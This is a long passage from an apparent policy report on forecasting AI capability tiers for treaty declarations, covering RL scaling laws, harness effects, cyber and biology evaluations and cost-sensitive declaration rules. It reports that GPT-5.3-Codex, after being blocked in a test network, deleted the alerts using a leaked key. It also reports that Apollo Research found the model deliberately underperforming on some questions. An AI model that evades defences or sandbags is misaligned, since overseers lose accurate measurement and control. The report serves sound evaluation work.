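The checks over time also covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so they show that a boundary can hold for newer models of familiar size, but not that a developer can extend it to a larger run than any before. The invented run of $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, for example, is 170 times the level in the table. A new training method could also raise the boundary, as the techniques behind GPT-5 may have done. Zhang and colleagues expect such a shift to appear as an unusual number of new models above the old curve, which can be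 observed only after those models exist.

### Predicting the gains from reinforcement learning

A developer could instead forecast the effect of its own reinforcement learning (RL). Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to study how scores rise during this stage. They fitted

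$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used for RL, $R_0$ is the starting score and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the score rises. With invented values of $R_0 = 30\%$, $A = 60\%$ and $B = 2$, the model would score 36% at half of $C_{\text{mid}}$, 45% at $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 54% at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$.

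Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, they extended the curve from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. They report that the later scores closely followed both forecasts. By training three times with the same recipe, they estimated the margin of error for the ceiling at about 2 percentage points.

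These forecasts reach only two or three times as far as the data, and they need results from the first part of the RL run, which a developer writing a declaration before pre-training does not have. The developer would also have to settle small technical details in advance, because the ceiling depends on them. In one experiment, calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that did better early in training had lower ceilings, so a short trial could lead a developer to choose a method with a lower ceiling.

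Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, came closer to what a declaration needs by using smaller models to predict a larger one. They trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and found that the share of wrong answers, $W$, followed a straight line on logarithmic scales:

$$\log W = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

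The rate of improvement $k$ increases with the number of parameters $N$ but levels off towards $K_{\max}$. If $k$ were 0.1, ten times as much RL compute would reduce wrong answers from 50% to about 40%. Tan and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and used it to predict $k$ for the 72-billion-parameter model. They report a close match, but that model is only 2.25 times as large as the largest model they fitted. The formula also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama reached only about 50% on the held-out test problems, compared with about 59% for the largest Qwen, so a developer can't just reuse the constants from another model family.

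The most complete attempt to connect the two stages of training uses chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pre-trained small models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning and then used RL on chess puzzles. From 36 combinations of pre-training and RL, they derived

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

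The function $f$ turns the pre-training loss $L$ into a score at a fixed amount of RL compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$. The function $g$ gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, which depends on model size $N$ and the number of pre-training tokens $T$. With Hoffmann's formula for the loss, a developer could use this equation to predict a score from its planned model size, data and RL compute before training.

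At the highest amount of RL compute, the ranking of models by pre-training loss matched their ranking by final score almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99 in absolute value). Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. But these models are tiny by current standards, and the equation became less reliable as scores approached their maximum. The equation also has no ceiling, because most of the RL runs were too short to show where one would be.

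Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* why a missing ceiling can matter. They fitted both a straight line and Khatri's S-shaped curve to two RL runs, then continued training to nearly twice the compute. Over the range used for fitting, the line and the curve were often almost indistinguishable, so a developer would not have known which forecast to declare. With further training, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted.

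Forecasts extend much further in reinforcement learning on games, where *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports reliable forecasts over a hundredfold increase in compute. The average game score did not rise smoothly, so the researchers used an Elo rating, which measures relative strength, as in chess. A treaty body would still have to work out which rating corresponds to a dangerous ability.

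### Gains outside the training subject

Forecasts are much weaker across subjects, which matters because a developer might train a model on mathematics and code while a treaty body worries about its ability in biology. Cheng and colleagues gave a Qwen model and a Gemma model the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. Their extrapolations were reliable for mathematics and for average scores but much less so for coding and planning. Tan and colleagues found almost no benefit outside mathematics, and their larger models became worse at logic puzzles.

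It is also hard to predict which individual problems a model will learn to solve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared forecasts of the gain on each problem for two base models. The best signal from the base model correlated with the actual gains at only 0.28 for one model and 0.16 for the other. Results from another post-trained version of the same base model predicted the gains better, at 0.37 and 0.28, but a new base model has no such version. If a tier depends on one critical skill, a good forecast of the average score may therefore be of little use in predicting that skill.

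The base model's failures can also be misleading. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that base models that solved more problems when given several attempts generally did better after RL, so a developer can get an early indication of post-RL performance with little compute. But on the hardest chess puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that RL sometimes promoted a correct move from less than a 5% chance to one of the model's top three choices. In other cases, RL strengthened a wrong move.

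### More attempts and longer reasoning

After training, people can still improve a model's results by using more computation when they run it. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or a user can run it many times and keep a successful attempt. Researchers have begun to forecast these gains too. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurately extrapolating how a model's error rate on a mathematics competition changes with the length of its reasoning.

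How much repeated attempts help depends on how a model's successes are spread over the problems. If the chance of solving problem $i$ in one attempt is $p_i$, the expected share solved within $n$ independent attempts is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^n$ over all problems. On BoxNet, a planning task, Cheng and colleagues' base Qwen model succeeded in 3.8% of single attempts. It solved 34% of the problems within 1,024 attempts because it had almost no chance on the rest. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved practically all of them. RL on mathematics raised the single-attempt rate to 9.9% and the share solved within 1,024 attempts to 51%.

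On mathematics tests, RL more often raised the score for one attempt but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. A user who can afford many attempts and has a way to recognise success might therefore do better with the base model on some tasks. This matters for security because a thief might steal an early checkpoint that looks weak on a single attempt. To forecast the tier, the developer would have to consider more than one version of the model and more than one number of attempts.

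### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The software around a model, often called a harness, can matter even more. It passes information to the model, carries out the model's actions and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives results for Astra, the model OpenAI placed at Critical for cybersecurity. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal, and humans can solve all of them.

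ARC Prize, which runs the test, used two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface. The model chooses which notes to keep as it plays. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that the model can continue from earlier work. OpenAI designed these features for its own models. ARC Prize tested each harness at six settings for how much the model reasons.

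| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | \$49,791 | 96.7% | \$23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | \$38,166 | 98.0% | \$21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | \$48,090 | 98.4% | \$19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | \$40,705 | 99.9% | \$18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | \$37,317 | 98.4% | \$18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | \$26,098 | 98.6% | \$17,332 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. At the high setting, changing the harness alone raised the score by 45 points and cut the cost by more than half, so a spending limit would not have held this system to the lower score. The reasoning setting made a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the Provider Adapter, so a developer can't forecast the effects of reasoning and the harness separately and add them up.

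Both scores are valid, but they serve different purposes. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter shows what Astra can do with the features its developer built for it. For a dangerous capability, the Provider Adapter score is closer to what a treaty body needs to know. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other can badly distort a trend. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness.

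OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, had already reported that retaining reasoning and compacting conversations tripled the scores of an existing model, Sol. Outsiders can make such changes too. Strands Agents, a harness vendor, claims that its software raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%, but the figure is unverified. Tools can add further abilities. In another ARC Prize experiment, Astra had a sandbox for running code and wrote its own search and planning programs for the games.

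ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure a dangerous ability, and its games have fixed rules and clear goals. Better memory may help less with laboratory work or an attack on a real network. But it could help with any long task, and a developer can add it in an afternoon to a model declared months earlier.

### What the declaration should specify

A forecast of the finished system's tier is meaningful only for a particular kind of post-training and use. Based on the evidence above, a declaration would need at least the following details:

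| Part of the plan | What the developer should state | What should reopen the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Methods, subjects of the training tasks and planned compute | A new method or subject, or substantially more compute |
| Help from other models | Which models will supply training examples or grade answers | A switch to a more capable model |
| Inference budget | Maximum length of reasoning and number of attempts per task | A higher limit on either |
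| Tools and software | Memory, code execution, internet access and the ability to run other models | A new tool or harness that raises scores above the forecast range |

The declaration should include help from other models because the compute used to train them can otherwise go uncounted. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include that of a larger model that generated its data. Whether or not the treaty counts that compute, naming the larger model in the declaration would alert officials that the small one may be unusually capable for its size.

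Developers change their software constantly, so reopening the forecast after every update would be impractical. A treaty could instead require them to repeat an agreed set of tests after major changes and reopen the forecast if the scores leave the declared range. They should run these tests with the strongest harness available, even if outsiders made it, since a simple standard one could miss most of the improvement.

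If a developer plans to release the parameters, its list of intended tools and training methods will cover only a small part of what happens to the model. The developer should therefore base the forecast on the capability boundary, with an allowance for better post-training in future. The forecast may also need to change even when the developer has changed nothing. If other developers' new models start to exceed the boundary for their compute, any declaration that relied on the old boundary is probably too low.

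## From test scores to a tier, and the forecasting record

Even a perfect forecast of a model's test scores would not determine its tier. Developers cannot directly test whether people could use the model to make a weapon or break into a well-defended network, so they test something safer and easier to measure, then judge how close it comes to the real danger.

### Passing every cyber test

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows how this judgement works for a programming model released in February 2026. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced ways to exploit software flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It linked each skill to a test.

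| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag | Break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden text | About equal | About equal | Planning a whole campaign against messy real systems |
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit real flaws in web applications without a description of the flaw | 87% | 90% | Flaws in operating systems and other software |
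| Cyber Range | Complete a many-step attack on a simulated network | 53% | 80% | Hardened targets with active defences, and the clutter of a real network |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach OpenAI's thresholds on all three. Because of the gaps in the last column, OpenAI regards passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for its High tier. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

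An outside test made the model's capability harder to judge. Irregular, a security company, gave a near-final version of the model a set of multi-stage attack scenarios with realistic constraints, and the model solved none of them. On Irregular's simpler network attacks, it succeeded 86% of the time. A forecaster who had predicted all these scores correctly would still have had to decide which mattered most.

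The scoring rule for the Cyber Range also makes 80% easy to misread. OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would pass about 81% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{16}$). The score therefore describes an attacker who can keep trying, which may not be possible on a defended network.

The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, did not reach High, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*. OpenAI later explained that the model lacked operational consistency. But on CVE-Bench, the test linked to consistency, the two models were only 3 percentage points apart, or about three attempts out of 102 (34 challenges, each run three times). The best published forecasts of ordinary test scores typically miss by 2 to 4 points, so a forecaster could not have reliably told these models apart on that test.

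The gap in the Cyber Range was wider, but four of its 15 scenarios were new. On the 11 older ones, the models would have scored 73% and 91%. OpenAI has repeatedly expanded this test as its models improved. That is a sensible way to look for dangerous abilities, but it makes a tier harder to declare in advance, because some of the scenarios that determine the tier may not exist when the developer plans the run.

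The model also got through one scenario in a way OpenAI had not intended. It set off so many alerts that the defences blocked it, but it then found a key in a log file, used the key to delete the alerts, and finished the attack. OpenAI fixed the mistake that exposed the key, and the model failed on later attempts. The lower result better measures the skill OpenAI meant to test, but it is not clearly a better measure of the danger, because real networks contain careless mistakes too.

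### Two expert baselines in biology

To assess the same model's ability in biology, OpenAI mainly used questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong, and compared the answers with those of experts. On a test of 108 questions about errors in published laboratory procedures, the median score among 19 scientists with doctorates was 42%, and every model OpenAI tested did worse. On another test, of 350 questions about virology experiments, the median expert scored 22.1%, and every model did better. A rule that placed a model in the High tier once it outperformed the median expert would therefore give different answers on the two tests.

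The baseline can depend on very few people's scores. On a third test, built from 52 unpublished procedures, OpenAI uses the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores (36.4%) as an indicative threshold. Two or three people's results largely determine that figure.

More experts would make the comparison more stable, but it would still only compare answers, and a novice trying to make a weapon also needs equipment, materials and practical skill. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports on research that comes closer to showing whether a novice could succeed. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, found that models could help shorten the design of plasmids, a key step in genetic engineering, from weeks to days. It concluded that some of the barriers that had restricted risky research to trained specialists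 were eroding. But speeding up one step does not show that a novice could complete all the others.

A model's score also depends on whether it refuses questions or deliberately underperforms. GPT-5.3-Codex refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 8.3% of the questions on one biology test, and GPT-5.2 Thinking did so on 30%. OpenAI counts these answers as correct when it decides on a tier, so that refusals do not lead it to underestimate the model's ability. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on purpose on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. Developers can learn little about either behaviour from trial runs, since both can come from post-training.

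OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology, as it had the rest of the GPT-5 series. It ruled out High in AI self-improvement more easily, since the model did about as well as its predecessor on one test of research engineering and slightly worse on another. This fits Righetti's point that low scores are more reliable evidence than high ones.

### Inferring one ability from others

If a dangerous ability rises and falls with ordinary ones, a forecaster could estimate it from the ordinary ones without testing it directly. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, developed a way to do this with models that others had already trained. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight common tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and similar abilities.

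Models that do well on one such test tend to do well on the others, so the eight scores contain a lot of repetition. Ruan and colleagues removed it with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. It finds the weighted combination of scores that explains as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second that explains as much as possible of the rest, and so on. The first combination, called PC-1, was roughly an average of all the tests and explained nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third emphasised programming alone. Together, they explained about 97%.

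For a model $m$ from family $f$, trained with $C_m$ FLOP, the team used two equations:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \text{score}_m \approx h\,\sigma(\beta \cdot S_m + \alpha)$$

$S_m$ is the model's set of three factors. The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how efficiently the family turns computation into ability. In the second equation, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is an S-shaped function, $\beta$ sets how much each factor matters for the task of interest, $\alpha$ shifts the curve, and $h$ is its ceiling. Only the first equation differs between families, so forecasters can fit the second using weak models from many developers.

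In an invented case with one factor, let $\beta = 1.5$, $\alpha = -4$ and $h = 1$. A model with $S = 2$ would score 27% on the task, and a model with $S = 3$ would score 62%. A developer that expected $S = 2.7$ but got $S = 3$ would have forecast 51%, which is 11 points too low.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to weaker models and checked them on stronger ones. They predicted several abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers, far better than they could from computation alone. They also predicted GPT-4's performance on two collections of agent tasks, which require many actions in a row, using only models that performed much worse. Scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, carried a lot of weight in both agent predictions. But the agent check was small, with only GPT-4 and Claude 2 held out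 on one collection and only GPT-4 on the other.

The team ran a stronger check in September 2024, testing the formulas it had published that May on 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions for the emergent tasks remained accurate. However, the team needed each new model's scores on the standard tests before it could predict the model's scores on the emergent tasks. A developer that has not started training has no such scores, so it would have to estimate $S$ from planned computation and earlier models in the same family. That estimate fails if the new model uses a better training recipe.

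The method offers a common unit, which tier definitions lack. Ruan and colleagues express a model's ability as the amount of computation that a model from Meta's Llama 2 family would need to match it. Two governments could at least agree on what a tenfold difference on this scale means. But the conversion differs between tasks, and someone would have to score a range of weaker models on a dangerous task before building a conversion for it. The scale would also be misleading if a developer's training data contained the answers to the standard tests, because the method does not account for this.

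### Forecasting the best agents

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a study by Apollo Research and the MATS research programme, forecast how well the best available agent would do on a given date. They compared six methods. Each starts from either a model's pre-training computation or its release date. It then goes directly to a test score or passes through a measure of general ability, either PC-1 or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The methods that use such a measure fit a straight line and then an S-shaped curve:

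$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

Here $x$ is the computation (on a logarithmic scale) or the date, $z$ is the measure of general ability, $y$ is the test score, and the other letters are fitted constants.

To find out which method worked best, the researchers sorted 38 models by release date and split them into four groups. They then used each method to predict each later group after fitting it to all the groups before it. The table gives the typical error in percentage points for the leading models, averaged over six tests.

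| Route to the test score | Starting from computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Starting from the release date gave the two smallest errors. The release date reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs, but it can't distinguish between two developers that release models on the same day.

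Even the smallest of these errors is at least twice as large as the errors in most of the trial-run studies, which predicted results for models with a known recipe. Some test periods were only two months long, so the errors could be larger for a run that ends a year after the forecast.

Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on three tests of agents. They made one forecast for agents with simple software and another for the best publicly known agents. RE-Bench had no results for the second group, so its forecast covers only agents with simple software.

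| Test | Simple agent, January 2026 | Best agent, January 2026 | Level of interest | Expected date | 95% interval for that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 54% | 87% | 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) | 55% | 66% | 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0, equal to human experts | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

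The intervals are wide compared with the length of a training run. The RE-Bench interval covers nearly eight years, so it would barely help a treaty body decide whether a run starting in 2026 will produce an expert-level AI researcher. All three intervals extend further after the central estimate than before it, because the researchers were less sure how late a level might be reached than how early.

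Whether such a forecast comes true depends heavily on the agent chosen for the comparison. With the researchers' own simple software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-Bench Verified tasks, while the best public agent using the same model solved 62.2%. An agent that scored 70% in January 2026 would therefore have beaten the forecast based on the simple software by 16 points and fallen 17 points short of the one based on the best agents. The curve for SWE-Bench Verified also assumes that a perfect agent would score 100%. If some of the test's automatic checks are faulty and reject correct answers, real scores will level off below 100% and the forecast will be too high near the top of the curve.

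Some of the researchers expected the opposite error. They thought the forecasts in Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) were too low because, as Apollo notes in its summary of the work, nearly all the models used to make them predated the spread of reinforcement learning for reasoning.

### A cyber trend that became steeper

AISI has tracked models' progress in cybersecurity by the length of the tasks they can complete. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the figure for the best models was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. Anthropic's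 Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

If the length doubles every $T$ months, it grows over $t$ months by a factor of

$$2^{t/T}$$

Starting from 16 minutes, a doubling time of 8 months gives 45 minutes after a year, and one of 4.7 months gives 94 minutes. Someone who had used the November estimate to declare a model due a year later would have had to double the forecast three months after making it, even though the training plan had not changed. Even the doubled forecast would have looked low compared with the next models' results.

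AISI warns that the trend is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. It also tested whether any single model was driving the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That was a reasonable check on the fit to past models, but it could not show whether later models would follow the same curve. A declaration based on a similar range would have understated the uncertainty.

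The trend in a related field, software, was steadier. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of software tasks that models can complete. AISI calculated from METR's results that this length had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. A forecaster who relied on this broader trend would have had little reason to expect the jump in cybersecurity, the narrower ability on which a treaty tier for cyberattacks depends.

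AISI could not say whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend, partly because its test had too few difficult tasks. The longest takes an expert an estimated 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI had also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the 80% length. By the time a model is ready, the test may therefore no longer be able to measure the length that was forecast for it.

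A model can also change considerably without getting a new name. AISI tested a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview on two simulated networks, giving it initial access to each. The checkpoint took over the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. No earlier model, including the previous checkpoint of Mythos Preview, had taken over the second network. A treaty body that had assigned "Mythos Preview" a tier based on the earlier checkpoint would have missed this change.

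### What OpenAI knew when it chose a tier

When OpenAI decided on cyber tiers for GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra in 2026, it had working models to test.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's conclusion | State of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cannot rule out High; treated as High | Ready for release, after outside tests of a near-final version |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Cannot rule out Critical | Working and under test, not yet released |
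| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Meets Critical | Two days before release |

Astra's case shows how late a tier can become clear. OpenAI based its August conclusion on evaluations from the previous few days, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By then the model could already do advanced work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published Astra's solutions to ten long-standing mathematics problems the weekend before, and that each solution cost about \$2,000 in tokens.

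Pre-training was therefore almost certainly over. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company's reasoning models learn to think through problems by reinforcement learning, and Astra could evidently do this. Some later training may have been unfinished. In mid-August OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the pause covered some of Astra's training and that the larger runs OpenAI held back for longer were for future versions. These posts do not give the share of Astra's training that remained on 7 August, but they show that OpenAI was judging a capable model partway through or near the end of post-training, while a developer making a forecast before training has only a plan.

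OpenAI took another 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm designation, and a high test score was not enough. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, it took control of a computer through a hardened web browser when the browser opened a single file. A developer that had correctly forecast the perfect ExploitBench score would still have had little idea whether the model could carry out that browser attack.

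Doubt that remains after testing also limits how certain an earlier forecast can be. Let $r$ stand for the possible test results. The probability that a developer should give a tier before training is the average of the probabilities it would give after seeing each result:

$$P(\text{tier}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{tier} \mid r)$$

Suppose a developer expects that testing the trained model will leave it either 70% or 10% sure that the model is Critical, and thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. Its forecast before training should be 40%, the average of the two. It could justify a forecast of 95% only if almost every plausible set of results would leave it about that sure. A developer can still be confident about a run far below the threshold, because nearly all the results it might see would rule the tier out. Near a threshold, a confident forecast from a training plan would be hard to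 defend, since OpenAI was unsure whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached one even when it had the finished model to test.

OpenAI anticipated one of these changes in general terms. In the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published in November 2025, it rated that model below High for cybersecurity but expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach High, but about three months after the statement, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. The expectation was broadly right, although OpenAI never confirmed that GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed the threshold. However, OpenAI gave no date or probability and did not refer to a particular training run. To work out how often tier forecasts are wrong, a treaty body would need records that pair the forecast for a planned run with the tier the finished model received, and this statement does not provide one.

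## Choosing which tier to declare under uncertainty

A forecast gives a range of possible results, but a treaty's duties would depend on which tier the developer declares. Declaring the most likely tier ignores how much worse one kind of mistake can be than the other.

### When to declare the higher tier

Suppose there are only two tiers. A developer that declares the higher one may pay for duties that the model turns out not to need, and a developer that declares the lower one may leave a dangerous model without the right safeguards. Let $c_{\text{needless}}$ and $c_{\text{missed}}$ be the costs of these two errors, and let $p$ be the probability that the model reaches the higher tier. Declaring the higher tier has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{\text{needless}}$, and declaring the lower one has an expected cost of $p\,c_{\text{missed}}$. The developer should therefore declare the higher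 tier when

$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{needless}} \le p\,c_{\text{missed}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p \ge \frac{c_{\text{needless}}}{c_{\text{needless}} + c_{\text{missed}}}$$

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives the same rule for software that sorts cases into two classes. Its example is a cancer diagnosis, where missing a tumour is far worse than a false alarm. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) points out that under this rule it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

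As an illustration, suppose a developer forecasts a score of 165 on some agreed scale, the higher tier begins at 170, and forecasting errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance of reaching the higher tier is

$$p = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{170-165}{\sigma}\right)$$

If missing a tier is ten times as bad as taking on needless duties, the cut-off is 1/11, or about 9.1%. The table gives expected losses as multiples of the loss from needless duties.

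| Standard deviation | Chance of reaching the higher tier | Expected cost of declaring lower | Expected cost of declaring higher | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 10.6% | 1.06 | 0.89 | Higher |
| 3 points | 4.8% | 0.48 | 0.95 | Lower |

Both rows have the same central forecast, but the declared tier changes at a standard deviation of about 3.7 points. A developer could therefore avoid the higher tier by slightly overstating its forecasting accuracy.

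The ratio of the harm from a missed tier to the harm from needless duties matters as much as the size of the error. If a missed tier is only five times as harmful, the cut-off is 16.7%, and the developer should declare the lower tier in both cases. If it is 20 times as harmful, the cut-off is just under 4.8%, and the developer should declare the higher tier in both. The treaty would therefore have to set the ratio, or each developer would choose its own.

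Some of the burden of extra duties is already visible. According to InfoCom, Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks and described the decision as independent of any safety incidents. The harm from a missed tier depends on thefts and attacks that may never happen, so governments would probably have to settle the ratio between the two by bargaining, as they did with the 150-kiloton limit.

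Elkan warns that people often measure such costs against different baselines. Duties cost money even when they are warranted, so $c_{\text{missed}}$ should be the harm that the duties would have prevented minus the cost of the duties. If the duties would prevent harm worth twice what they cost, the correct cut-off is 50%. A government that forgot to subtract the cost of the duties would set it at 33%.

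Caution also belongs in the cut-off, not in the forecast. A developer that adds 2 points to its forecast to be safe and then applies the 9.1% cut-off has counted the harm of a missed tier twice. This double counting can also happen with the capability boundary that Zhang and colleagues estimated, because their estimate already includes a heavier penalty for low forecasts. A developer that declared the higher tier whenever this boundary reached 170 would in effect be using a cut-off of 2%.

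### Estimating the error from past forecasts

To estimate the standard deviation, a treaty body would need a record of earlier forecasts and the scores the finished models achieved. It would subtract each forecast from the matching score and calculate the standard deviation of these errors. If earlier models beat their forecasts by 2 points on average, the developer should also raise its forecast from 165 to 167. With a standard deviation of 3, this would increase the chance of reaching the higher tier from 4.8% to 15.9%.

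A short record can easily make forecasts look more accurate than they are. Suppose the errors in five comparable runs averaged zero and had a standard deviation of 3. Student's t-distribution, the usual correction for so few results, raises the estimated chance that the model lands in a different tier than forecast from 4.8% to about 10.1%, enough to change the declaration. With ten runs, the corrected chance is about 7%.

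A treaty body could lengthen the record by adding older runs and those of other developers, but these may not be comparable. Errors from before reinforcement learning for reasoning became common are a poor guide to a run that relies on it. Typical errors also range from a few points for a base model with a known recipe to 8 points or more for the best agents.

The runs in the record may also have reached the higher tier more often than the runs the treaty covers. Elkan derives a correction for this, which is simplest when written in odds:

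$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

Here $b$ is the share of runs in the record that reached the higher tier, $b'$ is the share among the runs the treaty covers, $p$ is the original forecast and $p'$ is the corrected one. If half the runs in the record reached the tier but only a tenth of the runs the treaty covers do, the correction lowers a 30% forecast to about 4.5%. The correction assumes that the two groups differ only in how often runs reach the tier, and new training methods could easily make that assumption false.

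Comparable records may become easier to find. In November 2026, governments including Canada and Japan and companies including Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a non-binding declaration led by France. According to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the signatories plan a public repository of non-sensitive information about risk assessments, in a standard format so that models can be compared. The repository would help estimate the standard deviation only if developers also submitted the forecasts they made before training.

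Even a long record of predictions would not make their errors normally distributed. If an ability may appear suddenly, results can fall into two widely separated groups, and a single standard deviation describes neither group.

### Four forms of declaration

A treaty could require the forecast in several forms. Suppose the developer in the first row of the table is planning the hypothetical run described earlier.

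| Form of declaration | What the developer would submit |
|---|---|
| Single tier | Higher tier |
| Probability for each tier | Lower tier 89.4%, higher tier 10.6% |
| Presumed higher tier | Nothing, unless it can show that the chance is below 9.1% |
| Inputs only | $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, one trillion parameters, 29 trillion tokens, and the planned data and methods |

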